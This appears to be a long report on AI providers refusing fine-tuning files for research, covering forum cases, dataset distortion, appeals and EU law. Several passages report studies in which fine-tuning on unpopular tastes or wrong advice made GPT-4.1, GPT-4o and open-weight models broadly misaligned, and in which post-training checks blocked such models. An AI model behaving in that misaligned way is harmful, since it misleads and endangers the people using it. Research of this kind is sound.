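Ayala also ruled out deleting the violent examples that Microsoft's screen had flagged, because the classifier needed them. Microsoft had approved the organisation to run a model with modified content filters, but its training check did not take that approval into account. Ayala asked on the forum whether the approval could cover the training check too, and nobody answered.

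*Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* describes the best documented case. An academic was studying how well language models classify political discourse, using data that included some crude language and political debate. The task had run on GPT-3.5, but OpenAI refused the file for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing problematic examples, but the academic objected that this would remove a lot of data and make the resulting model no longer comparable with the others.

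Support then encouraged the academic to try again. The academic uploaded a different dataset, SemEval 2018, a public benchmark for detecting which side of an issue a tweet supports, and got the same refusal. They concluded that the screen was overzealous about either politics or offensive language. The data contained both, though most examples were short political statements. No one posted a solution in the thread.

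The SemEval refusal is better evidence than most forum complaints because other people can get the dataset and judge it themselves. But the academic did not say how the examples were formatted or what the model was supposed to answer, and either could have affected the result.

The last post in the thread seems to come from a different customer, whose data were election campaign emails and who had waited a month without a reply from OpenAI's researcher access team. OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse, since its terms prohibit political campaigning and a model trained on campaign emails might learn to write them. The month of silence is harder to defend, because a clear refusal would at least have let the customer move on.

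### What published studies report

Scientific papers rarely mention refusals like these. A researcher whose file is rejected can switch to another model or another question, and then has little reason to describe the failed attempt. No paper from 2025 or 2026 on hate speech or political science appears to report a rejected training file, though papers in mental health and alignment research come closer to doing so.

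In *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026) fine-tuned a model to pick out signs of depression, including suicidal thoughts, in online posts. They chose GPT-3.5 because, at the time, GPT-4 and other newer models had stricter limits on fine-tuning with material about self-harm and suicide. They don't say whether OpenAI had refused one of their files or they only expected it to.

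Fine-tuning clearly helped with this task, raising the overlap between the model's output and the reference answers from 0.60 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the restrictions had pushed the researchers towards an older model for a task in which mistakes about suicide risk could be serious. The mental health practitioners who reviewed the system considered its handling of risk the most ethically sensitive part. Choosing the older model also shortened the time the system could be used, since OpenAI had scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for a date that fell 11 days before the paper came out.

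OpenAI had accepted sensitive medical material before. *Exploring the role of AI in classifying, analyzing, and generating case reports* describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Dutch reports of assisted suicide to generate realistic fictional cases.

Alignment researchers' requests are more awkward because they sometimes train a model to misbehave to study the causes and test remedies. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning to more customers, the Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* recommended it to safety researchers but warned that its default moderation "might be an issue for some types of safety research".

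Tagade, Zhou and colleagues lost part of an experiment because of OpenAI's post-training check while working on *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They were testing whether emergent misalignment is connected to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. In one experiment, they showed each model pairs of news summaries, one of which it had written, and trained it to answer at random when asked which was its own. In a second round, they trained the models on unpopular tastes in art, which is known to cause misalignment.

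OpenAI blocked every GPT-4.1 model from this experiment, so Tagade and colleagues could measure the effect only on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. The random answers increased misalignment in both. They treat OpenAI's block as evidence that the same happened to GPT-4.1, which is plausible, but a failed check doesn't show how misaligned a model became.

The team did get other misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 through the check. One trained only on the unpopular tastes had an average misalignment score of 0.49 across four tests, compared with 0.03 for the original model. If the blocked models were worse, as the researchers believe, the published results for GPT-4.1 leave out the most severe cases, and anyone relying on those results alone would underestimate how badly this kind of training can go wrong.

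### Losing the hardest examples

In research on abuse or violence, the examples a screen flags are often the most extreme cases, so following advice to delete them does more harm than deleting a random selection would. Suppose the university group has 500 comments, and a screen flags 2% of those graded 0, 8% of those graded 1, 40% of those graded 2 and 80% of those graded 3.

| Grade | Comments | Flagged | Remaining | Share before | Share after |
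|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: harmless | 250 | 5 | 245 | 50% | 59% |
| 1: rude | 125 | 10 | 115 | 25% | 28% |
| 2: hostile to a group | 75 | 30 | 45 | 15% | 11% |
| 3: explicit threat | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 500 | 85 | 415 | 100% | 100% |

The group would delete only 17% of its file but 80% of its threats. The ten remaining threats would also be unusual, since the screen missed them, perhaps because they contain no violent words. The group could count each one five times to make up the original 50, but the grader would still learn from only ten distinct threats.

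The damage is easy to miss if the group also deletes flagged comments from its test data. A grader that never gives a 3 but is otherwise always right would score 90% on the original test data and 98% on the cleaned data. Microsoft's customers may face this problem with their validation files. Ayala's validation file would have been a poor test of the classifier without its violent examples.

Research on social media gives an idea of how much a toxicity filter can change a dataset. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) took 5 million US political tweets and removed those that scored above a toxicity threshold. They represented the meaning of each tweet as a set of numbers and compared the whole collection before and after filtering. The filter changed the collection about as much as removing four of its 67 topics would have. Removing tweets at random had no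 such effect.

Part of that change could come from the removal of insults, which a platform would want. To test this, Habibi and colleagues adjusted the numbers to remove the effect of toxicity, and the distortion remained. The filter had removed subjects that people tend to discuss in toxic language, as well as the language itself. The finding held for different toxicity scores, including one from OpenAI's moderation endpoint. A file screen may flag different texts, but a political scientist who deletes everything the endpoint flags will probably lose some topics more than others.

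Researchers may also lose a larger share of the comments about certain groups, because OpenAI acknowledges bias in its moderation models. If a screen flags comments about one minority more readily, the cleaned file will contain fewer of them, and a model trained on it will probably be worse at recognising abuse of that minority.

One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* may have encountered this selection while training a classifier. The customer reported that OpenAI occasionally accepted a subset of the data but refused the stratified subset. Researchers stratify a sample to give each class its proper share, so that rare classes don't disappear by chance. The accepted subsets may have passed because they contained fewer of the difficult examples, in which case the screen was letting through less representative samples. The customer didn't give enough detail to confirm this.

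### Comparing models that trained on different data

A study that compares two fine-tuned models normally trains them on the same examples. If GPT-3.5 trains on all 500 comments and GPT-4o mini on the 415 left after deletion, a difference in their scores could come from the models or from the 85 missing comments. The academic raised this objection to the advice from OpenAI's support staff.

Training both models on the 415 comments would make the comparison fair again, but the comparison would then show which model is better at grading mostly mild comments. The results also couldn't be compared with earlier ones from the full dataset, which is a particular problem for a public benchmark because researchers use one largely to compare their results with other people's.

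Content filters can greatly distort comparisons in studies that prompt models without training them. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark with questions hidden in stories, made 600 attempts with each model. Filters blocked 585 of the attempts with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and none of those with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 questions it answered. Counting the blocked attempts as wrong answers would bring its overall score near zero, while excluding them would leave a high score based on only 14 answers. *EnigmaForge* warns that uneven filtering "bends rankings in ways nobody reports".

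The filter responded to how a question was written as well as to its subject. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 questions in a formal style but accepted some of those written as prose. A researcher could therefore get a different ranking by changing how a benchmark is presented without changing what it tests.

Missing answers are a problem in hate speech research too. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), the model had to identify hateful memes, but 144 of the 487 it processed ended in a content policy refusal, leaving 343 answers. If 80% of those answers were right, the model's accuracy on all 487 memes could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, depending on how it would have judged the rest. The paper's table of right and wrong answers adds to the uncertainty because it is supposed to exclude the refusals but adds up to 487.

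Hidden safeguards can make results hard to interpret even when the provider accepts the training file. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by researchers at Canada's National Research Council, compared GPT-4o mini with two open-weight models after fine-tuning all three on the same harmless datasets. The open-weight models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, but GPT-4o mini became less likely. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had applied extra safeguards during training or use. They couldn't separate the effects of any such safeguards from those of fine-tuning, and wrote that such measures "obscure research conclusions".

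The same team also had to change its test partway through. OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for "Political Campaigning", almost certainly because the benchmark included ten requests to promote political beliefs, which tested whether the model would refuse. The team couldn't resolve the matter before its deadline, so it dropped those ten questions and continued with the other 430. This probably made little difference to the overall score, but it removed the benchmark's whole category on political persuasion.

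### Studies that nobody can repeat

To repeat a study of a commercial model, another team needs the original data, the same base model and a provider that still accepts the file. Providers can tighten their checks without telling anyone. A customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* complained of investing time and money in a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* reused the data and settings from a model that OpenAI had passed. The new model should have matched the old one, but OpenAI blocked it.

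A team that meets such a refusal can't easily tell what has changed. The first researchers may have used an earlier version of the screen, had an exception they didn't mention, or submitted a file near the limit that happened to pass. Few papers would help, because researchers don't normally report how a dataset fared in a provider's checks.

Studies that use hosted models are also hard to replicate because a provider can change a model's behaviour while keeping its name, whereas researchers can preserve an exact copy of an open-weight model (Hilbig 2026, *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*). Hilbig compared five open-weight models with four commercial ones on 34 classification tasks from political science, without fine-tuning any of the models. The best open-weight model matched or beat the best commercial one on nine tasks. On average it was only 0.015 behind on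 the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was about 0.05 behind on the most complex tasks.

A political scientist who just needs a good classifier may therefore lose little accuracy after a refusal from OpenAI. A refusal is a much bigger problem when the commercial model is itself the subject of the research. Tagade and colleagues included GPT-4.1 because they wanted to study misalignment on a commercial fine-tuning service, where they thought defences mattered most. Their open-weight results can suggest what happened to the blocked models but can't replace the missing measurements.

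Researchers have little time left to repeat any of the work on OpenAI's service. Only active fine-tuning customers can still check whether OpenAI refuses SemEval 2018, and they can do so until the service stops taking new jobs in January. Microsoft plans to keep GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, but submitting the data there would test Microsoft's screen instead of OpenAI's.

### Why a provider might still refuse

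Some research data would produce a harmful model no matter who trained it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several subjects, and every dataset made the model significantly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. The researchers wanted to understand misalignment, but their models would have been just as harmful in a careless customer's public product.

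From this point of view, OpenAI's post-training check worked as intended when it blocked the models in Tagade and colleagues' experiment. The training data consisted of news summaries and opinions about art, so a screen for harmful text would have found little, but the models were probably quite badly misaligned. OpenAI would have needed to know a good deal about the researchers and their precautions before releasing the models.

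The argument is much weaker for the university group's grader, which is meant to answer with a number and a short label. Fine-tuning could still weaken its refusals of other requests, but rejecting the file because its prompts contain abuse doesn't address that risk. OpenAI's decisions also didn't match how dangerous the resulting model would be. It accepted insecure code, a known cause of misalignment, from Tagade and colleagues, but refused the academic's benchmark of tweets.

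A provider also can't establish a customer's purpose from a training file. Anyone can write "for academic research" in the instructions, and the same set of labelled tweets could help a political scientist study polarisation or help a government find its critics. Even an honestly stated purpose can change, for instance if a company later buys a student's model.

A file shows what the model would learn to write, which is usually enough to distinguish counterspeech from hate speech. A provider could use this to approve many of the files that screens now reject because of the prompts in them. It would still have to ask the customer who will use a stance classifier and for what.

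Even researchers who lose data to these safeguards may support them. The Canadian team had to drop ten questions and couldn't explain its results for GPT-4o mini, but still called OpenAI's safety measures "appropriate and responsible steps" for any company that offers fine-tuning.

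## What a researcher can do after a rejection

After a rejection, a researcher should save the notice and the job's event log before changing anything, then work out which part of the process failed. A formatting mistake, a refusal over content and a fault in the provider's service can look alike at first, and rewriting the examples won't fix a fault in the service.

### Working out what failed

| What failed | Typical signs | First response |
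|---|---|---|
| File format or access | An early error that mentions JSON, encoding, length or permissions | Correct the file or the account settings |
| File screen | A notice before training about usage policies, types of harm or licence terms | Compare the project with the policy |
| Post-training check | A block after training, often with named categories | Read the category results |
| Provider's service | "Internal error", or several automatic attempts at the same step | Check the status page and rerun the same file |

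The timing of a rejection is a good clue to which check caused it. On Amazon's Bedrock, early errors appear within the first few minutes, according to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, while training usually takes hours. A post-training check can't fail until training has finished.

The wording of an error message is less reliable. On Bedrock, "failed during preprocessing" points to a formatting fault such as a missing field. Ayala's notice from Microsoft also contained the words "Preprocessing Summary", but that file had failed because of violent content. Bedrock's "unexpected error" message can mean a fault at Amazon, in which case AWS advises customers to retry the job. If "AccessDenied" appears after that message, the customer's account lacks a permission and a retry will fail too.

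A provider's status page can confirm a fault. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning jobs experiencing delays* (2025) covers an incident in which the company announced a fix, found two hours later that new jobs couldn't start, and reported full recovery almost three hours after that. Rereading training data during those hours would not have helped. But the status page doesn't show every fault. In May 2026, a customer found nothing on it while OpenAI's safety test was repeatedly breaking down.

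If the finished model fails OpenAI's test, OpenAI shows the category results in the job's "moderation checks" section and in the event log.

### Comparing the project with the policy

If the provider objected to the content, the researcher should reread the usage policy and check whether it allows the intended use of the finished model. Policies restrict what people do with a model, so counting offensive words in the file won't show whether the project breaks one.

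Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud company, forbids customers from identifying content for a government to censor, but the same part of the policy allows content moderation. The university group's comment grader would probably be acceptable if a newspaper used it, but not if a ministry used it to silence its critics.

A file can also break a rule unrelated to its subject. Anthropic doesn't let customers train AI models on Claude's answers without permission, so a group that used Claude to write its labels would need to ask before training on them.

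AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to check the policy before investing in any engineering. It says that some restrictions are absolute, while the provider may lift others through an exception process. A researcher whose project falls under an absolute restriction should change provider or project, because explaining the work will not get it approved.

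OpenAI's moderation endpoint is only a rough guide to whether a file will pass, since files with clean scores still fail. Its scores are more useful for describing a dataset to someone else. If the endpoint flags 85 of the group's 500 prompts and none of its answers, that is worth telling a reviewer because it shows that the abuse is in the prompts rather than in the answers the model learns to write.

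### Deciding whether the study can lose the data

Providers usually advise customers to remove or correct the problematic examples. Researchers should ask whether they would have removed those examples if the provider hadn't objected. Duplicates, comments in the wrong language and personal details that the study doesn't need may be worth deleting. But a study of threats should keep the threats, and deleting whatever a classifier flags tends to remove the most important cases first.

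If the effect is unclear, the group can measure it on an open-weight model. It would fine-tune the model once on all 500 comments and once on the 415 that the endpoint doesn't flag, then test both versions on the same separate, unfiltered set of comments. If the first version recognises 42 of 50 threats and the second only 20, the smaller dataset can't support the study, and the group should ask for a review or change models. A difference of two or three threats could easily be due to chance.

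Adding data can also spoil a study. OpenAI advises adding examples in the categories the model failed and retraining, which makes sense for a company releasing a product. But in an experiment on why models become misaligned, the extra examples might remove the behaviour the researchers set out to observe.

### Asking for a review

If a file fails the check against Anthropic's terms, AWS refers the customer to its support staff. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells safety researchers who have received a warning or lost access by mistake to appeal through the help centre. OpenAI doesn't say whether this appeal also covers refused files, but the help centre is the obvious place to start.

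The person who reads the request will know nothing about the study, so the request should begin with the job's identifier, the model, the time and the exact wording of the notice, and then explain the purpose, the data and the safeguards. The university group might write that its model returns a grade from 0 to 3 with a short label, that a local newspaper supplied the comments under a written agreement, that four named researchers will have access, and that they will delete the model in June. The request should also mention any ethics approval, and should attach the comments themselves only if the agreement with the newspaper allows it.

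Specific questions are easier to answer than a general complaint. The group could ask which of OpenAI's two grounds for rejection applied and whether a person can review the file. Support staff could answer both questions without revealing any flagged lines.

OpenAI's requirements for biologists who want fewer restrictions give some idea of what a provider finds persuasive. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, a purpose that fits the institution's mission, and a willingness to supply more documents. An independent researcher will struggle to meet the requirements for authority and institutional purpose, and might do better to apply jointly with a university.

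Some customers have waited a month without a reply from OpenAI. Researchers should set a date after which they'll go ahead with another model, even if they may have a legal right to an explanation.

### What repeated attempts cost

Many customers on OpenAI's forum have kept editing and resubmitting their files until one passed or they gave up. This seems to waste more time than money, since Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails its content checks and OpenAI apparently didn't charge for the blocked $500 job. If each round of editing, uploading and waiting takes half a day, ten rounds take a working week. Even if the last file passes, a research group can't justify the resulting dataset's contents on scientific grounds.

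Repeated refusals might also count against the account, though no provider has published a clear rule. OpenAI can cut off an organisation for repeated violations in its requests to GPT-5 and later models, but it doesn't say whether a refused training file counts as a violation. Anthropic says that running into a block doesn't by itself mean someone has broken its policy, but it is referring to blocked answers rather than rejected training files. OpenAI's FAQ for researchers includes a question about what to do if the company seems to have banned an account because of someone's research, so this has presumably happened to more than one person.

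Uploading a long series of slightly different files from one account looks much like an attempt to probe the screen, so after a first refusal over content it is safer to write to the provider than to upload another version. Opening a second account would be worse. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection, or a different account to get around a ban. Researchers who share an organisation's account have more reason to be careful, since a suspension could stop their colleagues' work too.

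### Access programmes and exemptions

Several providers give approved customers free credits or looser safeguards. These benefits are a reason to apply, but no provider has published a promise to exempt training data from the file screen under the programmes described below, so a researcher shouldn't expect approval to get a rejected file accepted.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program provides credits for research in areas that include alignment and misuse. Its description of alignment research mentions fine-tuning, but OpenAI's usage policies still apply in full. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and expects to issue credits four to six weeks after a review ends, so credits from the December round will probably arrive after its fine-tuning service stops taking jobs on 6 January.

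OpenAI's schemes for biologists loosen the safeguards on the model's answers, not the screening of fine-tuning data. Under the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, models can give more detail on subjects with both beneficial and dangerous uses, but OpenAI still blocks anything connected with weapons. Under the Trusted Access scheme, an organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most organisations must cover third-party claims that result from a breach of the terms.

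OpenAI's newer academic offers don't help with fine-tuning either. The academic plan for its biology model excludes API access, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to the natural sciences, engineering, computer science and mathematics, which leaves out political scientists and most other people who study hate speech.

Anthropic's verification programmes do not cover Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model on Bedrock's fine-tuning list. According to Anthropic, its Cyber Verification Program adjusts the safeguards on much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, in three tiers that range from defensive work to owner-authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. When fine-tuning for Haiku opened, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully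 managed service for fine-tuning Claude. A security researcher could therefore have Anthropic's approval to use Opus 5.5 for penetration testing and still have a training file for Haiku refused.

Anthropic also gives free credits to researchers. Its External Researcher Access Program supports work on AI safety and alignment but doesn't cover unreleased models. Anthropic says its AI for Science Program is mainly for biology and the life sciences.

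Microsoft lets every customer adjust the severity thresholds on a finished model's filters, but customers need approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme. According to *Modified Content Filtering form rejected* (nonplasmic, 2025), nonplasmic wanted the filters removed completely because they were too strict, and Microsoft rejected the application. A volunteer moderator recommended applying again with a detailed account of the use and the compliance measures. But approval wouldn't have changed the fine-tuning checks, as Ayala's organisation discovered.

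Amazon has a similar scheme for its own Nova models. Approved businesses can adjust moderation settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but not the controls that protect children and privacy, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). AWS presents this as a way to process or generate sensitive content and doesn't mention training data. The settings still appear in AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first version of Nova. Google documents no content screen for tuning data, so its customers have no documented check to seek an exemption from.

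| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access | Researchers at academic or research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | Reviewing applications this month |
| OpenAI, Life Science Special Access | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers | Through an account representative |
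| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Organisations with a verifiable research purpose | Fewer restrictions on its main models | Online form |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification | Security teams, authorised testers and some researchers | Adjusted safeguards, by tier | Covers models released in November |
| Microsoft, modified guardrails | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme | Filters partly or fully off | Online form |
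| Amazon, Nova moderation settings | Approved businesses | Adjustable settings on Nova Lite and Pro | Through an account manager |

Providers may make exceptions they don't publish, as OpenAI apparently does for its image rules. A lab with an account representative can therefore ask them about its training file, even if the published terms list no exception for it.

### Moving to an open-weight model

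A researcher who gives up on one provider could try another, but some of those options are ending too. Microsoft gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and guaranteed training on GPT-4o only until about the end of September.

The group can avoid the provider's checks by downloading an open-weight model and training it on the university's own machines. It can then use all 500 comments, choose any training method and examine the model afterwards. It loses this control if it tunes the same model through a cloud company. Microsoft names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 in its description of the fine-tuning checks, so a customer can't tell from it what happens to a file for the open-weight models Microsoft also tunes.

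Privacy is another reason to train locally. Microsoft promises not to share customers' training data with OpenAI or other customers, and not to train general-purpose models on it without permission. That may be enough for a newspaper, but a hospital's rules may forbid uploading patients' records at all. A researcher who trains locally doesn't have to show confidential data to a provider's reviewer.

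Replication is probably the strongest argument for switching to an open-weight model. The group can keep an exact copy of the original model and give other researchers what they need to repeat every step, if the licences on the model and the data allow it. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on OpenAI's service is available only until OpenAI retires the base model.

Tuning a model oneself mainly requires hardware and skill. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 GB of memory, one with 32 billion takes 64 GB, and one with 70 billion takes 140 GB. Training needs more memory, but far less extra if it adds a small set of new weights instead of changing all the existing ones. The smallest model will fit on a good desktop graphics card, while the largest needs several specialised processors and someone who knows how to run them. Hosted tuning is simpler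 to budget for, since Microsoft charges for tuning open-weight models by the amount of training text.

A small model is a sensible first choice for grading comments. Microsoft reports that CoStar, a property company, fine-tuned Ministral-3B for home searches because it was fast and cheap. A vendor's success story is weak evidence, but Hilbig's 2026 comparison also suggests that open-weight models are good enough for most classification in political science. The most complex tasks may need a larger model. Alignment researchers could start with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, for which Tagade and colleagues have published misalignment results.

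Open-weight models can refuse requests too, so the group should test a few with its own comments before choosing. AWS's solutions architects recommend measuring how often a model completes the task, which subjects it refuses, how good its answers are, and whether small changes in a prompt alter its behaviour.

After training the model, the group also has to do the safety testing that a provider would otherwise have done. A grader that answers dangerous requests shouldn't go on a public website, even if its grades are accurate.

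An open-weight model can't replace a commercial one in a study of commercial models. But researchers lose less by switching to open-weight models than they might expect, because few of the leading closed models are available for hosted fine-tuning anyway. The main recent exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which researchers can fine-tune only through Google.

### What to report in the paper

A refusal belongs in the methods section even if the study went ahead with another model. In the depression study by Alotaibi and colleagues, a single sentence would have settled whether OpenAI had refused a file. The university group's report might contain the following:

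| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Service and stage | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, file screen |
| Model | gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 |
| Date and attempts | 2 December 2026, one attempt |
| Notice | Full text in the appendix; no category or line numbers |
| Request for review | Sent 3 December; no reply after four weeks |
| Data removed | None from the main study; 85 of 500 comments in a comparison |
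| Effect on results | The open-weight model recognised 84% of threats with all the data and 40% without the 85 comments |

The full model name is important because "GPT-4.1 mini" alone doesn't identify a version. If the paper gives scores from the moderation endpoint, the full name of the moderation model is important too. OpenAI retired an older family of moderation models in October 2025, so nobody can recalculate their scores.

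Researchers should keep their own copies of notices, logs and test results. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test their models, to close on 30 November 2026, and anyone who had stored results only there may have lost them.

If a group edited and resubmitted its file, the paper should give the number of attempts and describe what the group removed, by class and subject, so that readers can judge the resulting bias. It doesn't need to list which edits changed the decision, since that would mostly help people who want to get harmful files accepted.

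Papers should also mention files that passed on the first attempt. Otherwise, even a large collection of reported refusals couldn't show how often providers refuse research data.

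## Judging the process: reasons, appeals and outside access

An outsider can rarely tell whether a provider was right to refuse a particular file, because that would require both the customer's data and the provider's scores. The process is easier to judge, since much of the evidence about rules, notices and appeals is public and an assessor can check it without reading any training examples.

### Six tests for a provider

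A fair process would publish its rules and error rates, give a reason for each refusal, provide review by a person, produce consistent results and give notice of changes. OpenAI and Microsoft both fall short on most of these.

| Test | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Detailed usage policy, but no limits for training files | Four categories of harm, but no severity limit for training data |
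| Reason with each refusal | Verdict only for text files, categories for finished models | Categories, sometimes with the number of flagged examples |
| Review by a person | A general appeals route that doesn't mention training files | Sample notices ask the customer to fix the data and offer no review |
| Consistent results | Customers report different verdicts on the same data | Customers report image files that passed one month and failed the next |
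| Notice of changes | 30 days for the latest policy, none known for the screen | None known for the screen |
| Published error rates | Accuracy figures for the public moderation endpoint only | None for the fine-tuning checks |

OpenAI does best on published rules, though a researcher may find some of them hard to apply. Its current usage policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. A team that repeated the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo to see whether fine-tuning still weakens a model's refusals would be testing safety, probably without being asked. But the same policy allows customers to use OpenAI's models for research and "model evaluation and benchmarking", so careful readers could disagree about whether the experiment is allowed.

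The policy also lets OpenAI make exceptions for specific partners, case by case. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it wants to do, which safeguards it has and what it will commit to. The only example in the policy is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. OpenAI doesn't explain in the policy how to apply or how long a decision takes.

OpenAI handles changes to its written policy well. It announced the latest version on 21 October 2026, 30 days before it took effect, and keeps a list of changes going back to 2021. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the new version in four points, none of which concerns the screening of training files. Changes to the screening can matter more to customers than changes to the policy's wording, but customers have had to infer screening changes from refusals.

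The evidence of inconsistent results comes from a few forum posts, so nobody outside the companies knows how common the problem is. A provider could screen a sample of files twice and publish how often the verdict changes. If 40 of 1,000 files got a different verdict the second time, customers would know that refusals are sometimes due to chance. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because repeated uploads of one file may look like an attempt to probe the screen.

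OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), has a section on "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but the section gives no error rate. It reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one in an internal test, which doesn't show how often either model flags harmless material.

According to the same report, OpenAI uses a "specially trained version" of its Moderation API on shared ChatGPT conversations and on GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build. If OpenAI also uses a special version on training files, that would help explain why files with clean scores from the public endpoint still fail. It would also mean that the published accuracy figures describe a different classifier from the one that screens training files.

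These reports don't cover training files. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services covered as ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the Sora video generator and the developer forum. OpenAI therefore reports on its moderation of the forum, where customers complain about refused files, but not on the refusals.

To produce a useful error rate, a provider could have people review a random sample of refused files and publish the share refused by mistake. It would need to break the result down by subject. Suppose the reviewers looked at 200 refused files and found 30 mistakes, or 15%. If 24 of those mistakes were among 30 files from hate speech researchers, the error rate would be about 80% for that group and less than 4% for everyone else.

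### Where an appeal goes

OpenAI's usage policy says customers can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake in enforcing it. In a saved copy of the October 2025 policy, the word "appeal" links to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which gives an email address for the trust and safety team and a link to the support service. The policy's next sentence links to a form for people who want to hear about changes to the policy, not for appeals.

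That page lists actions a customer might want to appeal, such as closing an account, issuing a warning, blocking a search result or removing a forum post. Refusing a training file isn't among them, but the list is illustrative, so a refusal could still qualify as an action "based on your content or activity". OpenAI promises to reverse any action a customer successfully appeals, which for a training file would presumably mean accepting it. Whether OpenAI would treat such a request as an appeal or as an ordinary support question is unknown.

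OpenAI has an appeal form for people whose accounts it has deactivated. The form asks for the identifiers of the user and the organisation. A researcher whose file was refused normally still has a working account, so a request about the file sent through this form would probably reach the wrong team.

According to OpenAI's 2024 report, a person reviews appeals against account closures. But a customer in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* reported an automated rejection and was told to appeal again, with no indication of how long that might take. A person may have made the decision even if the message was automated, but the customer had no way of knowing. OpenAI hasn't promised that a person will review appeals over rejected training files.

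OpenAI already has an appeals process for individual GPTs that customers build. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* explains that the builder of a restricted GPT can edit it to comply with the rules or, in some cases, appeal through a link in the notification email. The builder may be able to keep using the GPT privately during the review, but can't change it. A similar link in a rejection notice would let the university group request a review of its 500 comments without working out whom to contact. Freezing the file during the review would also stop a customer from quietly replacing it with another.

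OpenAI's usage policy supports the case for human review, since it forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as education, employment and medicine unless a person reviews them. A refused training file is rarely as serious as a refused job or loan, but in both cases people can catch some of the mistakes that automated systems make. A doctoral student who loses a year's project may also consider the stakes high enough to warrant human review.

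Companies can also publish how appeals turn out. According to Anthropic figures quoted by No AI Lockout, a website about account bans, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded. That percentage doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic was judging its own decisions. Similar figures for training files would still show whether an appeal has a realistic chance of success.

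### Whether European law requires a reason

The nearest thing to a legal duty to explain a refusal is Article 17 of the DSA. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a hosting service must give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts them because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty covers four kinds of restriction:

- limits on the visibility of specific content, including its removal
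- limits on payments
- suspension or termination of the service, in whole or in part
- suspension or termination of the user's account

The law also prescribes what the statement must contain. OpenAI's notice for a refused text file would leave out a good deal of it.

| Required content | OpenAI's notice |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction | The job has failed |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Too many violating examples, or an attempt to create violating outputs |
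| Any use of automated means | A reference to "our moderation system" in some versions |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | The usage policies in general, with no explanation |
| How to challenge the decision | Nothing |

The statement must be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. A provider could argue that it can't reasonably give line numbers because they would help people evade screening. That argument would be harder to make for withholding the category, which Microsoft already names, or the way to appeal.

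All of this depends on whether Article 17 applies to hosted fine-tuning, and there are decent arguments on both sides. The DSA defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at the user's request, and its introductory text gives cloud computing as an example. A customer who uploads a training file asks the provider to store it. If the provider then refuses to train on the file because the file breaks its usage policy, the provider has arguably withdrawn part of its service because of the customer's content. Article 17 does not limit the duty to public posts, and universities and companies also count as users.

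A provider would answer that it sells training, not storage, and keeps the file only as long as the job requires. Even if the storage counts as hosting, the provider may keep storing a file it won't train on, in which case it hasn't restricted the hosting. A private training file also has no audience, so a refusal can't reduce its visibility. Declining to start a job is also different from suspending or ending a service the customer already had.

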